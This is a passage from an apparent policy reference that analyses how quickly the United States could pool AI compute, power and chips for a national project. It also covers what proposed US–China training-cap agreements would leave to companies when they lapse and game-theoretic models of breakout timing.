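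Pooling accounts for only about half of the two years that Berg and Ho expect a national project to gain. Most of the rest seems to come from putting every chip into a single run, which no lab does. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development compute at the companies Epoch AI has studied. A typical final run may therefore use an eighth of a lab's compute or less. A lab could train a much larger model on its own, but it would have to stop most of its experiments and give up revenue from customers. A government could go without that revenue for longer than a company with lenders could.

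Stopping the experiments would be a problem for either a company or a federal project. Labs normally make smaller runs to find faults before a much larger one, and Berg and Ho concede that these take time. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took longer to train and needed far more people than expected. A project that jumped from today's runs to one a hundred times larger would take a considerable risk with its only pool of chips.

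Companies can also pool some compute by contract. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Rivals are less likely to rent out the chips they need for their own best models, so a full merger of the five labs' compute would probably require federal pressure or an order.

Pooling would produce this gain only once. Afterward, the project could grow only as fast as the country's total supply of chips, whereas OpenAI has been growing faster than that by taking a larger share. Still, a 3.5-fold gain is far larger than the 30 to 54 percent from the extra federal budget, and it requires no new chips. It depends mainly on Washington's authority to make companies hand over control, more than on money.

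### The 7.4-gigawatt power estimate

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the largest American power plant can generate. They conclude that a national project could supply this much power at a single site without much difficulty. Their estimate of the power needed is probably too low by a factor of two and a half.

Berg and Ho start with a server of eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10 percent for cooling and other losses brings this to about 1,400 watts, so 27 million such chips would need 38 gigawatts. They then assume that chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year, so each year's chips need about 29 percent less energy for the same work. This roughly halves the total, to about 18.5 gigawatts. Finally, they multiply by the 40 percent utilization rate to get 7.4 gigawatts.

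The utilization step is the mistake, because a chip that achieves 40 percent of its rated arithmetic speed still draws most of its full power, even though it spends much of its time waiting for data. The site must also be able to supply all the chips when they are under heavy load at once. Without the utilization step, the requirement is about 18.5 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* supports this higher figure. It reports that 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, and at that ratio 27 million would need at least 18.

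No existing or planned site comes close to supplying the 18.5 gigawatts the project would need. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November at about 1 gigawatt for its computing equipment, and the largest under construction at about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. But the project wouldn't have to use one site. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case, and Ostrovsky expects companies to link data centers by fiber-optic cable when their training runs need more power than the largest plants can supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20–30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. A project spread over many of them could get that much power by taking over capacity that companies were building anyway.

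### What federal priority orders could speed up

A priority order requires a supplier to fill one customer's order before others. The Defense Production Act allows such orders, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power called the AAA rating. Berg and Ho would use priority orders to get power equipment sooner. This would help the favored project, but it would speed up the country's total AI building only if the equipment were diverted from customers outside AI or the supplier could produce more.

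The waits below are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column is an inference from who makes each item and who else wants it.

| Need | Estimated wait | Likely effect of a priority order |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | about half a year | Moves the project up the queue |
| A large data center | 1–2 years | Speeds up one site, mostly by delaying others |
| A data center of a gigawatt or more | 1–3 years | Speeds up one site, mostly by delaying others |
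| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years | Little |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years | Moves turbines between projects |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Little |

**Data centers.** xAI built Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but larger sites take longer. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Even xAI, the fastest builder, has struggled to keep up its early pace. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that Colossus 2 had reached 200 megawatts in six months and could reach a gigawatt three months later. In November 2026, well over a year after work began, Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment.

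Some of this time is hard to shorten. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data center, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Skilled workers are scarce too. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* counts more than 5,000 people at the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 workers, and the country has about 800,000 electricians. A priority order could get one site its cooling equipment sooner, but it wouldn't increase the number of electricians. Faster permits would save time without taking anything from another builder. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although not every data center needs one.

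For power, Berg and Ho point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027. That would cover their figure of 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5 gigawatts. They acknowledge that much of the new capacity was going to data centers anyway, so giving a federal project first claim on those turbines would mainly delay other AI sites.

The government could redirect electricity from existing plants without waiting for construction. Berg and Ho calculate that expanding the planned supply at Abilene or at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares would be about 10 and 29 percent. Texas might manage that in an emergency, but Pennsylvania would have serious trouble. A less disruptive way to get power sooner is for data centers to partly shut down at times of peak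 demand. Ostrovsky reports that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent this way, the grid could free up 76 gigawatts. Regulators could encourage this by connecting flexible sites faster, though operators still have technical problems to solve.

**Chip factories** are the hardest part to speed up. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is TSMC's supply of wafers, not electricity. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, partly because the specialized machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

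Whether putting AI orders first would produce more AI chips depends on how much of each component other customers use. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. Factories could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer phone and computer chips. But the extra processors would be of little use without more memory and packaging, and hardly any customers outside AI use these. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, also describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint.

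Federal money could increase chip production more than a priority order could, but too late for the first months of a breakout. CNAS reports that chipmakers hesitate to expand partly because they have overbuilt before, when demand turned out to be inflated. A federal promise to buy the output for several years would remove some of that risk, but the new production would take at least two years to arrive.

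**Imports.** The federal government can tell Nvidia which American customer to supply first, but it has no such authority over factories in Taiwan or South Korea. Epoch AI finds that growth in American investment in computers since mid-2023 has closely tracked imports of AI processors. The United States already gets 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so even if the government could divert all the rest from foreign buyers, including the chips China makes for itself, the American supply would rise by less than 40 percent.

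Berg and Ho recognize that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and could also cut off its supply of chips. Federal money would then buy very little new hardware for years, so the project would have to rely on the chips already in the country, nearly all of which belong to companies.

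## What proposed agreements would leave in company hands when they lapse

Companies own nearly all the AI chips in the United States today, but an agreement could change which chips they own, or what they can do with them, long before the agreement lapses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips running under inspection. Finke's proposed terms would let companies keep buying more chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the stock of chips grow enormously, with an arrangement for destroying most of them if the deal broke down.

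Companies could resume training quickly under the first two sets of terms. If the destruction in Plan A went ahead, they would need new investment and probably public money. They might also have to wait for Congress or the President, because an American law that enforces a treaty doesn't automatically end when the treaty does.

| Text | Who owns and runs the chips | Permitted use | How the limits end | What companies have the next day |
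|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Apparently companies, in monitored facilities | Existing models and small training runs | The US and China agree to lift them, or the agreement fails | Working chips, but few active research teams |
| Finke | Companies, as now | Anything except training above the cap | After five years, or on withdrawal with four months' notice | More working chips than at the start |
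| Plan A | Companies, in data centers open to the rival's auditors | Business use, and training up to a shared limit | By agreement around 2040, or by breakdown | After a breakdown, perhaps only chips held in storage |

### Chips kept running under inspection

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

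The text is not entirely clear about ownership, but it probably means that companies would keep their chips and serve customers with them while inspectors watched. Its first article allows only parties to the agreement, meaning states, to "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read literally, this could mean nationalization, but the sentence is meant to exclude countries that haven't joined, and the article on training refers to runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction".

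The hardware would be ready almost immediately after a lapse, because customers' payments would have kept paying for the chips' power, cooling and technicians. At 40 percent of rated speed, the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in xAI's Colossus 1 could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half hours. A training run the size of Grok 3's, about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Berg and Ho's figures, would take 39 days.

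The research teams would fare worse. The draft bans research that advances toward superintelligence and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. After a long agreement, many of them would have moved to other fields. Companies might also have to unlock their own hardware, because the draft calls for tamper-resistant devices on chips to distinguish training from ordinary use. A device that blocked training could delay the restart until somebody removed it or supplied a key, but one that only reported the chip's activity would not.

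A company that wanted the ceiling raised lawfully would have to persuade both the US and Chinese governments, because they are the first two members of the council that governs the agreement, which can act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting them, including a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe. They acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret foreign project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. In that case the government would make the decision to break out, even if companies supplied the chips.

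### A stock of chips that keeps growing

Finke assumes a cap on the compute used to train a model and expects that companies could still deploy systems at least as powerful as today's without restriction. Under those assumptions, a company could keep buying chips to serve customers. Even if worldwide sales stayed at the 2026 level implied by Epoch AI's figures, about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, the world's stock would grow from 50 million to 200 million in five years, less whatever wore out. Companies could keep every training run under the cap and still have up to four times as many chips when the cap ended.

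The five-year period is Finke's proposed term, during which a new organization would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. The four months' notice for withdrawal is fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

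Leaving out the withdrawal clause might not keep a country in the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider made progress toward more advanced AI than the signatories have. Finke also assumes that the signatories can't switch off each other's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations, so they would have little physical means of enforcing the agreement.

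Finke warns that companies could use the final years of a fixed term to prepare for its end. A very large data center takes one to three years to build, so a company might start one in the third year of a five-year term. During the last year, it could order chips, test new methods in runs below the cap, and agree on financing that becomes available the day the term expires. None of this would break a limit on training runs.

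Finke suggests that the parties might have to amend the limits to cover such preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A data center built for a future training run can look just like one built to serve customers. Inspectors could forbid both, at a high cost to the companies, or allow both and accept that training could restart quickly.

Governments have prepared for the end of treaties in the same way. The United States broke ground on missile interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, on June 15, 2002, two days after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In August 2019 it tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned such tests. The Pentagon had been able to begin development in 2017 because the treaty allowed work short of a flight test. In both cases the government owned the program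 and paid for the preparation, whereas under a compute cap companies would do most of the preparation with their own money.

Companies that build capacity to restart training when an agreement lapses would be taking a risk, because governments often settle renewals late. Washington and Moscow extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, only days before it was due to expire in February 2021. If an AI agreement were renewed that late, a company that had built for a restart would have more capacity than it could use for training, although it could sell the excess to customers. Preparing is therefore safer for a company with a large cloud business than for a lab that only trains models.

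Companies would also have some influence over whether the conditions for relaxing the cap are met. Finke expects those with a financial stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any such condition, whether or not the result serves the condition's purpose. If the condition were a safety test, they might train models to pass that test. Washington would still vote on renewal, but it would base its vote partly on evidence the companies had produced.

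### Plan A and the destruction of new data centers

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends Plan A but does not predict it. Its authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The plan described in *Executive summary*, a digest of the scenario, starts with a temporary halt to all new training runs, probably using devices that restrict chips to running existing models. Training later resumes under joint rules. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, but would have to use licensed data centers that the other country's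 auditors could inspect. The two governments would raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate and then pause again in the mid-2030s.

Companies would also have to publish their training methods. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's authors, new competitors could then buy compute and train frontier models with it. Spending would matter more after a lapse, because no lab would have much of a lead in secret methods.

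The number of chips would grow throughout the deal. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, uses the plan's growth rates to calculate that world compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In 2040, the United States would have 35 percent of the total, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. Forethought estimates that if the deal broke down and companies kept all this compute, they could progress hundreds of times faster than before the deal.

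The plan is meant to prevent that. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that data centers built after the deal should be destroyed if the deal breaks down, and he described two ways to do this. New chips could be designed to stop working without regular codes from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, while China built its own in Canada. The country about to lose a data center would probably destroy the chips to keep the other from seizing them.

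Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from this destruction. Forethought says these stores would match the countries' compute before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. If so, the United States would lose more than 99.9 percent of its compute in a 2040 breakdown, but it would then have ten times as much as China, up from less than twice as much the day before.

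Whoever controlled the American store would therefore control nearly all the compute available for a restart. The published descriptions have countries holding these chips but don't specify whether a company or a federal agency would control access to them. Chips kept idle for a decade earn nothing, so a company would probably want the government to pay for them. A federal agency might then hold most of the country's usable AI chips for the first time, and a restart would begin when it decided to release them.

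The destruction might never happen, though. Forethought argues that if China caught the United States breaking the deal and destroyed the American data centers, it would lose its own in return, along with its improved position relative to the United States. If it raced instead, both countries would keep their data centers. The losses from destruction would be immediate, and larger still if chip factories and robots also had to be destroyed to prevent quick rebuilding. Forethought expects enormous political pressure against destruction, and points out that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to lift export controls on its chips.

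This is the most convincing objection to treating Plan A as a case in which companies end up with nothing. But even if China didn't destroy the data centers, the companies wouldn't regain control of them, because they would still be in Mongolia and their chips would still need Chinese codes. American companies could use them for a breakout only if China kept sending the codes or someone had defeated the locks. China might have more say than either the companies or the US government over how much compute the companies could use.

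Plan A also has no orderly way to end. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, faults the plan for giving governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's compute. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, the author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Companies would have no expiry date to prepare for, and little reason to prepare openly when a suspicious rival could destroy their data centers.

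That estimate also makes private financing look doubtful. A 50 percent chance of breakdown over ten years, spread evenly, is nearly 7 percent a year. If every breakdown destroyed the data centers, lenders would want about 7 percentage points added to their usual interest rate. For comparison, SpaceX's lenders were expecting about 7.75 percent in total in October 2026. The true risk would be lower, because the estimate includes agreements that merely weaken, but the government might still have to insure the data centers before anyone would build them. That would make federal money important well before a lapse.

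### Starting again without the chips

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher agreement that would decommission existing chips and the industry that makes them. They say a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

Halting construction would leave companies better off than destroying their chips, at least for a few years. Forethought leans toward starting with a ban on building new compute and chip factories, while software improves slowly. A contributor to Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, which might gain 15–30 years in many cases. Companies would keep their existing chips under either proposal. However, Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, so unless the agreement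 allowed replacements, little of the original stock would still be useful after 15 years.

Replacing the computing power that the five leading labs used in December 2025 would cost roughly $275 billion, more than Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026. That estimate covers about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at Berg and Ho's implied price of about $45,000 each. The largest companies could still raise money from advertising, software and retail, but their lenders would have just seen governments ban or destroy the product they were financing. If the chip factories had also closed, money alone wouldn't be enough to restart quickly. A federal promise to buy the factories' first years of output might be the only way to reopen them.

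The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 offers a rough comparison. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships and stop building battleships for years. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. The US Navy began building its first new battleship in October 1937, with money from Congress, and the ship entered service in April 1941. Private shipyards could build warships but had no reason to until the government ordered them.

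### The American law that could outlast a treaty

An international agreement binds governments. The draft by Scher and colleagues bars each country from permitting training runs above the ceiling by anyone in its jurisdiction, so the United States would need domestic rules to stop OpenAI or Google. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is enforceable as domestic law only if its own terms take effect directly or Congress passes a law to implement it. Congress would almost certainly have to pass such a law for a compute cap, particularly to make breaking the cap a crime.

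Presidents can usually end the international obligation by themselves. Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge without settling who has the power to end treaties. In 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over military sites, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice the law required before it announced the withdrawal. Congress later barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It could protect an AI agreement in the same way, although no court has ruled on whether such a bar is constitutional.

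The statute would stay in force if the treaty ended. In 1990, fifteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, Congress made it a federal crime to develop biological weapons, and that law would remain if the United States left the convention. The closest parallel to a compute cap is the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol limits their production, but American manufacturers also have to obey limits that Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Those limits would still apply if the United States withdrew from the protocol.

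Congress can also write a law that expires with the agreement. Most of the statute implementing the free trade agreement with South Korea, for example, expires the day the agreement terminates. If an AI statute had a similar clause, companies could resume large training runs as soon as the President's withdrawal took effect. Otherwise, the cap on training runs would stay in force until Congress repealed it. Ending Senate debate on a repeal normally takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could keep the cap on American companies after it had ended for everyone else.

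The domestic law might come before the treaty. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He suggested requiring frontier labs to use about 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and training. Congress also started with domestic regulation for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. In 2020, it ordered American companies to cut their production and use of them, almost two years before the Senate approved the international agreement to reduce them. A compute cap passed before any treaty would not be tied to a treaty's expiration.

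If Congress left the details of a cap to an agency, the President would have more control, but changing the rules could still be slow. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the Environmental Protection Agency didn't finish replacing the Obama administration's greenhouse gas standards for cars until spring 2020. Carmakers had to follow the old rules in the meantime. An AI statute could avoid this delay by letting the President waive the cap in an emergency, though companies would still have to wait for the President to do so.

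A President could also decline to enforce the law. Congress prohibited app stores from carrying TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner sold it, and Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. Apple and Google, which had removed the app, waited for the attorney general's assurance that they wouldn't face penalties before restoring it in February. An AI company might accept a similar promise for a training run. Its lenders would have more reason to hesitate, because a later administration could still seek penalties.

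## Models of how fast a breakout would run

Waiting for a repeal, a license or a new data center does a country more harm if a rival is already training. Gan's model of a two-country pause gives a rough estimate of how long a country could wait. After a one-year pause, the leading country would have 8.6 months to restart before a cheating rival caught up, and after a two-year pause it would have 5.7 months. It could restart in time with data centers that were already running, but a new one that took a year to build would be finished too late in either case.

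These figures depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. They also assume that each country acts as a single decision-maker, although several American companies might restart separately. Competition would probably speed the companies up, but a single project with all their chips could be even faster.

### How Gan's model works

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a period of rapid progress that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The leading country needs 18 months at full speed, with half its compute spent on research that makes models stronger.

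Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. The speed of progress depends on how much of it goes to research:

speed = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. Compute quadruples every year, so the speed a country could reach from the same starting point doubles every year. Research productivity also rises tenfold over the period, as AI does more of the research.

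A country that pauses can therefore go faster when it restarts. Progress that takes 18 months without a pause would take 11.2 months after a one-year pause, 6.5 after two years and 3.6 after three.

The rival country, or follower, starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

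Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and must rely more on its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Halving the rate of diffusion, perhaps through better security at the labs, would lengthen this to 14.9 months.

If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*, where *G* is the gap when the leader stops and *δ* is the diffusion rate. In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows, so the later it starts cheating, the sooner it catches up. The leader's response window is what remains after subtracting the time it needs to restart:

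response window = catch-up time − restart delay

The leader must discover the breakout and decide to respond within this window. With no restart delay, the window is 12 months at the start of a pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The gap in capability stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less time.

### Where the 6.89-month threshold comes from

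Gan uses game theory to estimate how long the window must be for both governments to keep the agreement. Each government receives a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it holds back while the other advances. A government that discovers cheating restarts, because racing gives it 1.0 and holding back gives it 0.6.

The governments can pay for monitoring to discover cheating sooner. If *m* is the expected number of discoveries per month and *w* is the window in months, a cheater escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

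*m* × *w* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Each government gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring subtracts 27 times *m* from that gain, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a minimum window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed either side's gain from the agreement.

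The inputs are illustrative, as Gan repeatedly points out. The 18-month period, the 12-month catch-up time and the lead of four to eight months are forecasters' judgments from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The payoffs depend on how much governments value survival and strategic control, and Gan had no evidence about that.

The date changes greatly under other plausible inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. Gan's payoffs are also based on lower risks of catastrophe than those in the AI Futures Project's example.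 With the higher risks, cooperation would be worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

A negotiator therefore shouldn't rely on month 18.9. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. A doubling every six months matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, but worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly. A cap on training would also probably reduce company spending. If an agreement stopped all construction, the window wouldn't shrink.

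### An example with three restart delays

The example below is this reference's own, not Gan's. It subtracts each of three restart delays from Gan's catch-up times: zero months for private clusters that are already running, four months for a very fast new site, and 12 months for a slower federal build. All figures are in months, and a result of zero means that the follower catches up before the leader can restart.

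| Pause so far | Catch-up time | Window with no delay | Window with a 4-month delay | Window with a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 8.61 | 4.61 | 0 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 7.10 | 3.10 | 0 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 1.74 | 0 |

With no delay, the window stays above the 6.89-month threshold until month 18.9. With a four-month delay, it falls below the threshold about four months into the pause. With a 12-month delay, it never reaches the threshold.

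Assuming no delay is probably too optimistic even for clusters that are already running, because companies might have to rehire researchers or unlock their chips. Gan calculates that a one-month delay would bring the limit forward from month 18.9 to 14.8, and a two-month delay to 10.9.

Whoever holds working chips has the advantage, because large data centers can't be built quickly. Companies hold those chips today, though a federal agency might hold the usable ones if Plan A broke down. The government could still lead a breakout without its own data center if the President ordered the companies to restart. If they did so the same day, the restart delay would be zero.

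Waiting four months for a license would delay a restart as much as four months of building, even if the company's clusters were already running. The speed of a restart depends on both chips and permission, so fast private hardware doesn't show that companies would choose the restart date.

The 6.89-month threshold concerns whether governments would keep an agreement. Once the agreement has ended, the leader may only need to restart before the follower overtakes it. A four-month delay would be short enough for that until about month 33 of a pause, but a 12-month delay would be too long from the start.

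Being overtaken might not matter much. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits for the full 36 months of the agreement. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader then restarts with much more compute and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, a country could wait a year for a federal data center, provided the data center was large enough. Chips that are already running are decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could put it to military use before its rival recovered.

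In the cases so far, the follower cheats. In an American breakout, the leader would cheat, and the question is how long China, the follower, would have to respond. Gan's main example assumes 12 months. In a variation, the leader gains a decisive advantage once it has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months at full speed. That would take only 7.0 months after a one-year pause and 3.9 months after a two-year pause. American companies' spending during a pause could therefore cut China's time to respond, even if the companies obeyed every limit on training.

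### Forethought's calculation for Plan A

Forethought makes a related calculation for Plan A, a deal that would restrict new software methods while the stock of chips kept growing. The danger is a surge in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make such a surge about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase in compute by 2033 would make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), so a surge that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks.

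By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, the surge would be about 600 times as fast and might take less than a day. The 600 figure depends heavily on how fast compute grows in the late 2030s. Plan A's supplement gives a range that works out to 26 to 100 percent a year, and Forethought uses the middle. With the ends of the range instead, the surge would be roughly 240 or 1,600 times as fast.

The surge would be slower under Gan's square-root relationship. A hundredfold increase in compute would make research ten times as fast, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. In a 2040 surge, it would take nearly four days. No one has tested either relationship over such a large increase in compute, and the speed of a surge in 2040 depends heavily on which is more accurate.

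Forethought's calculation also assumes that more compute speeds up every part of the surge. A reader of the essay objected that some steps take a fixed time, such as an experiment that needs a week to show its result, however many chips are available. Suppose a tenth of the year's work couldn't be sped up. The other nine-tenths would shrink to 13 days in 2033, but the fixed part would still take about 36. The surge would take seven weeks instead of two, and no amount of compute could bring it below five.

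Other omissions could make the surge faster than Forethought's figure. Under Plan A, companies would publish their algorithms and governments would forbid the dangerous ones. A company or country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. The extra compute might also allow a surge that a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented.

*Plan A* acknowledges the problem and proposes destroying the new data centers in response, according to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the data centers were not destroyed, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. That estimate is closer to Gan's relationship than to Forethought's.

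Kokotajlo called Forethought's proposal to halt construction first a very reasonable alternative, but he preferred Plan A's approach for several reasons. He argued that governments can destroy a data center but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm, and that new methods are more likely to break existing safety techniques than larger versions of familiar models are. He also argued that with plenty of compute, developers could use safer designs that were ten times less efficient.

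Kokotajlo also described how the threat of destruction could fail. In his scenario, some American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and a new President who favors AI lets them proceed. Other governments have doubts but aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so they leave the data centers alone. The companies make the case for a breakout, but they need a President who agrees with them.

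If a surge took a few weeks, federal officials might decide when it started but then have almost no time to review results or change course. To control the pace, they would need to have limits in place and people inside the labs before the restart.

### Several companies restarting separately

A country with a single decision-maker restarts when that person or body chooses, but if several companies are free to restart, the most eager one sets the date. If each of five companies had an independent 20 percent chance of restarting in the first month after a lapse, the chance that at least one did would be 67 percent. Real companies wouldn't decide independently, though. One restart might prompt the rest to follow, or fear of the same regulator might hold them all back.

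Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models how much of its compute each lab chooses to spend on research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership, but faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. In the model, a year's head start makes a lab's odds of beating a rival 2.5 times as high.

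| Labs | Share of compute spent on research | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 |
| Three under a common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 |

A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs as a group. Progress is much slower under this rule than in a race, partly because labs have no commercial reason to hurry if they all slow down equally. When three labs race, each also counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard, a measure of catastrophe risk, by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under a common rule.

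Gan assumed the 18 months for three labs and set the strength of competition to reproduce it. The change in speed with the number of labs is a result of the model, but it also depends on the other inputs. For example, progress under the common rule is so slow partly because Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25 percent chance, the labs' best common research share rises to 0.72 percent, which would shorten the 69 months to about 48.

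The model is also less reliable for the short, fast period that would follow a long pause. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes labs settle on a 50 percent research share, and keeping the original strength gives a faster race. A restart after a one-year pause would take 11.2 months at full speed, so the 18-month case may understate how hard companies would race after a lapse.

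Persuading one company to hold back would achieve little. If one of three companies cut its research to the level set by a rule binding all three, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. Gan calculates that this would bring 27 percent of that rule's risk reduction. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, since each would gain by speeding up again.

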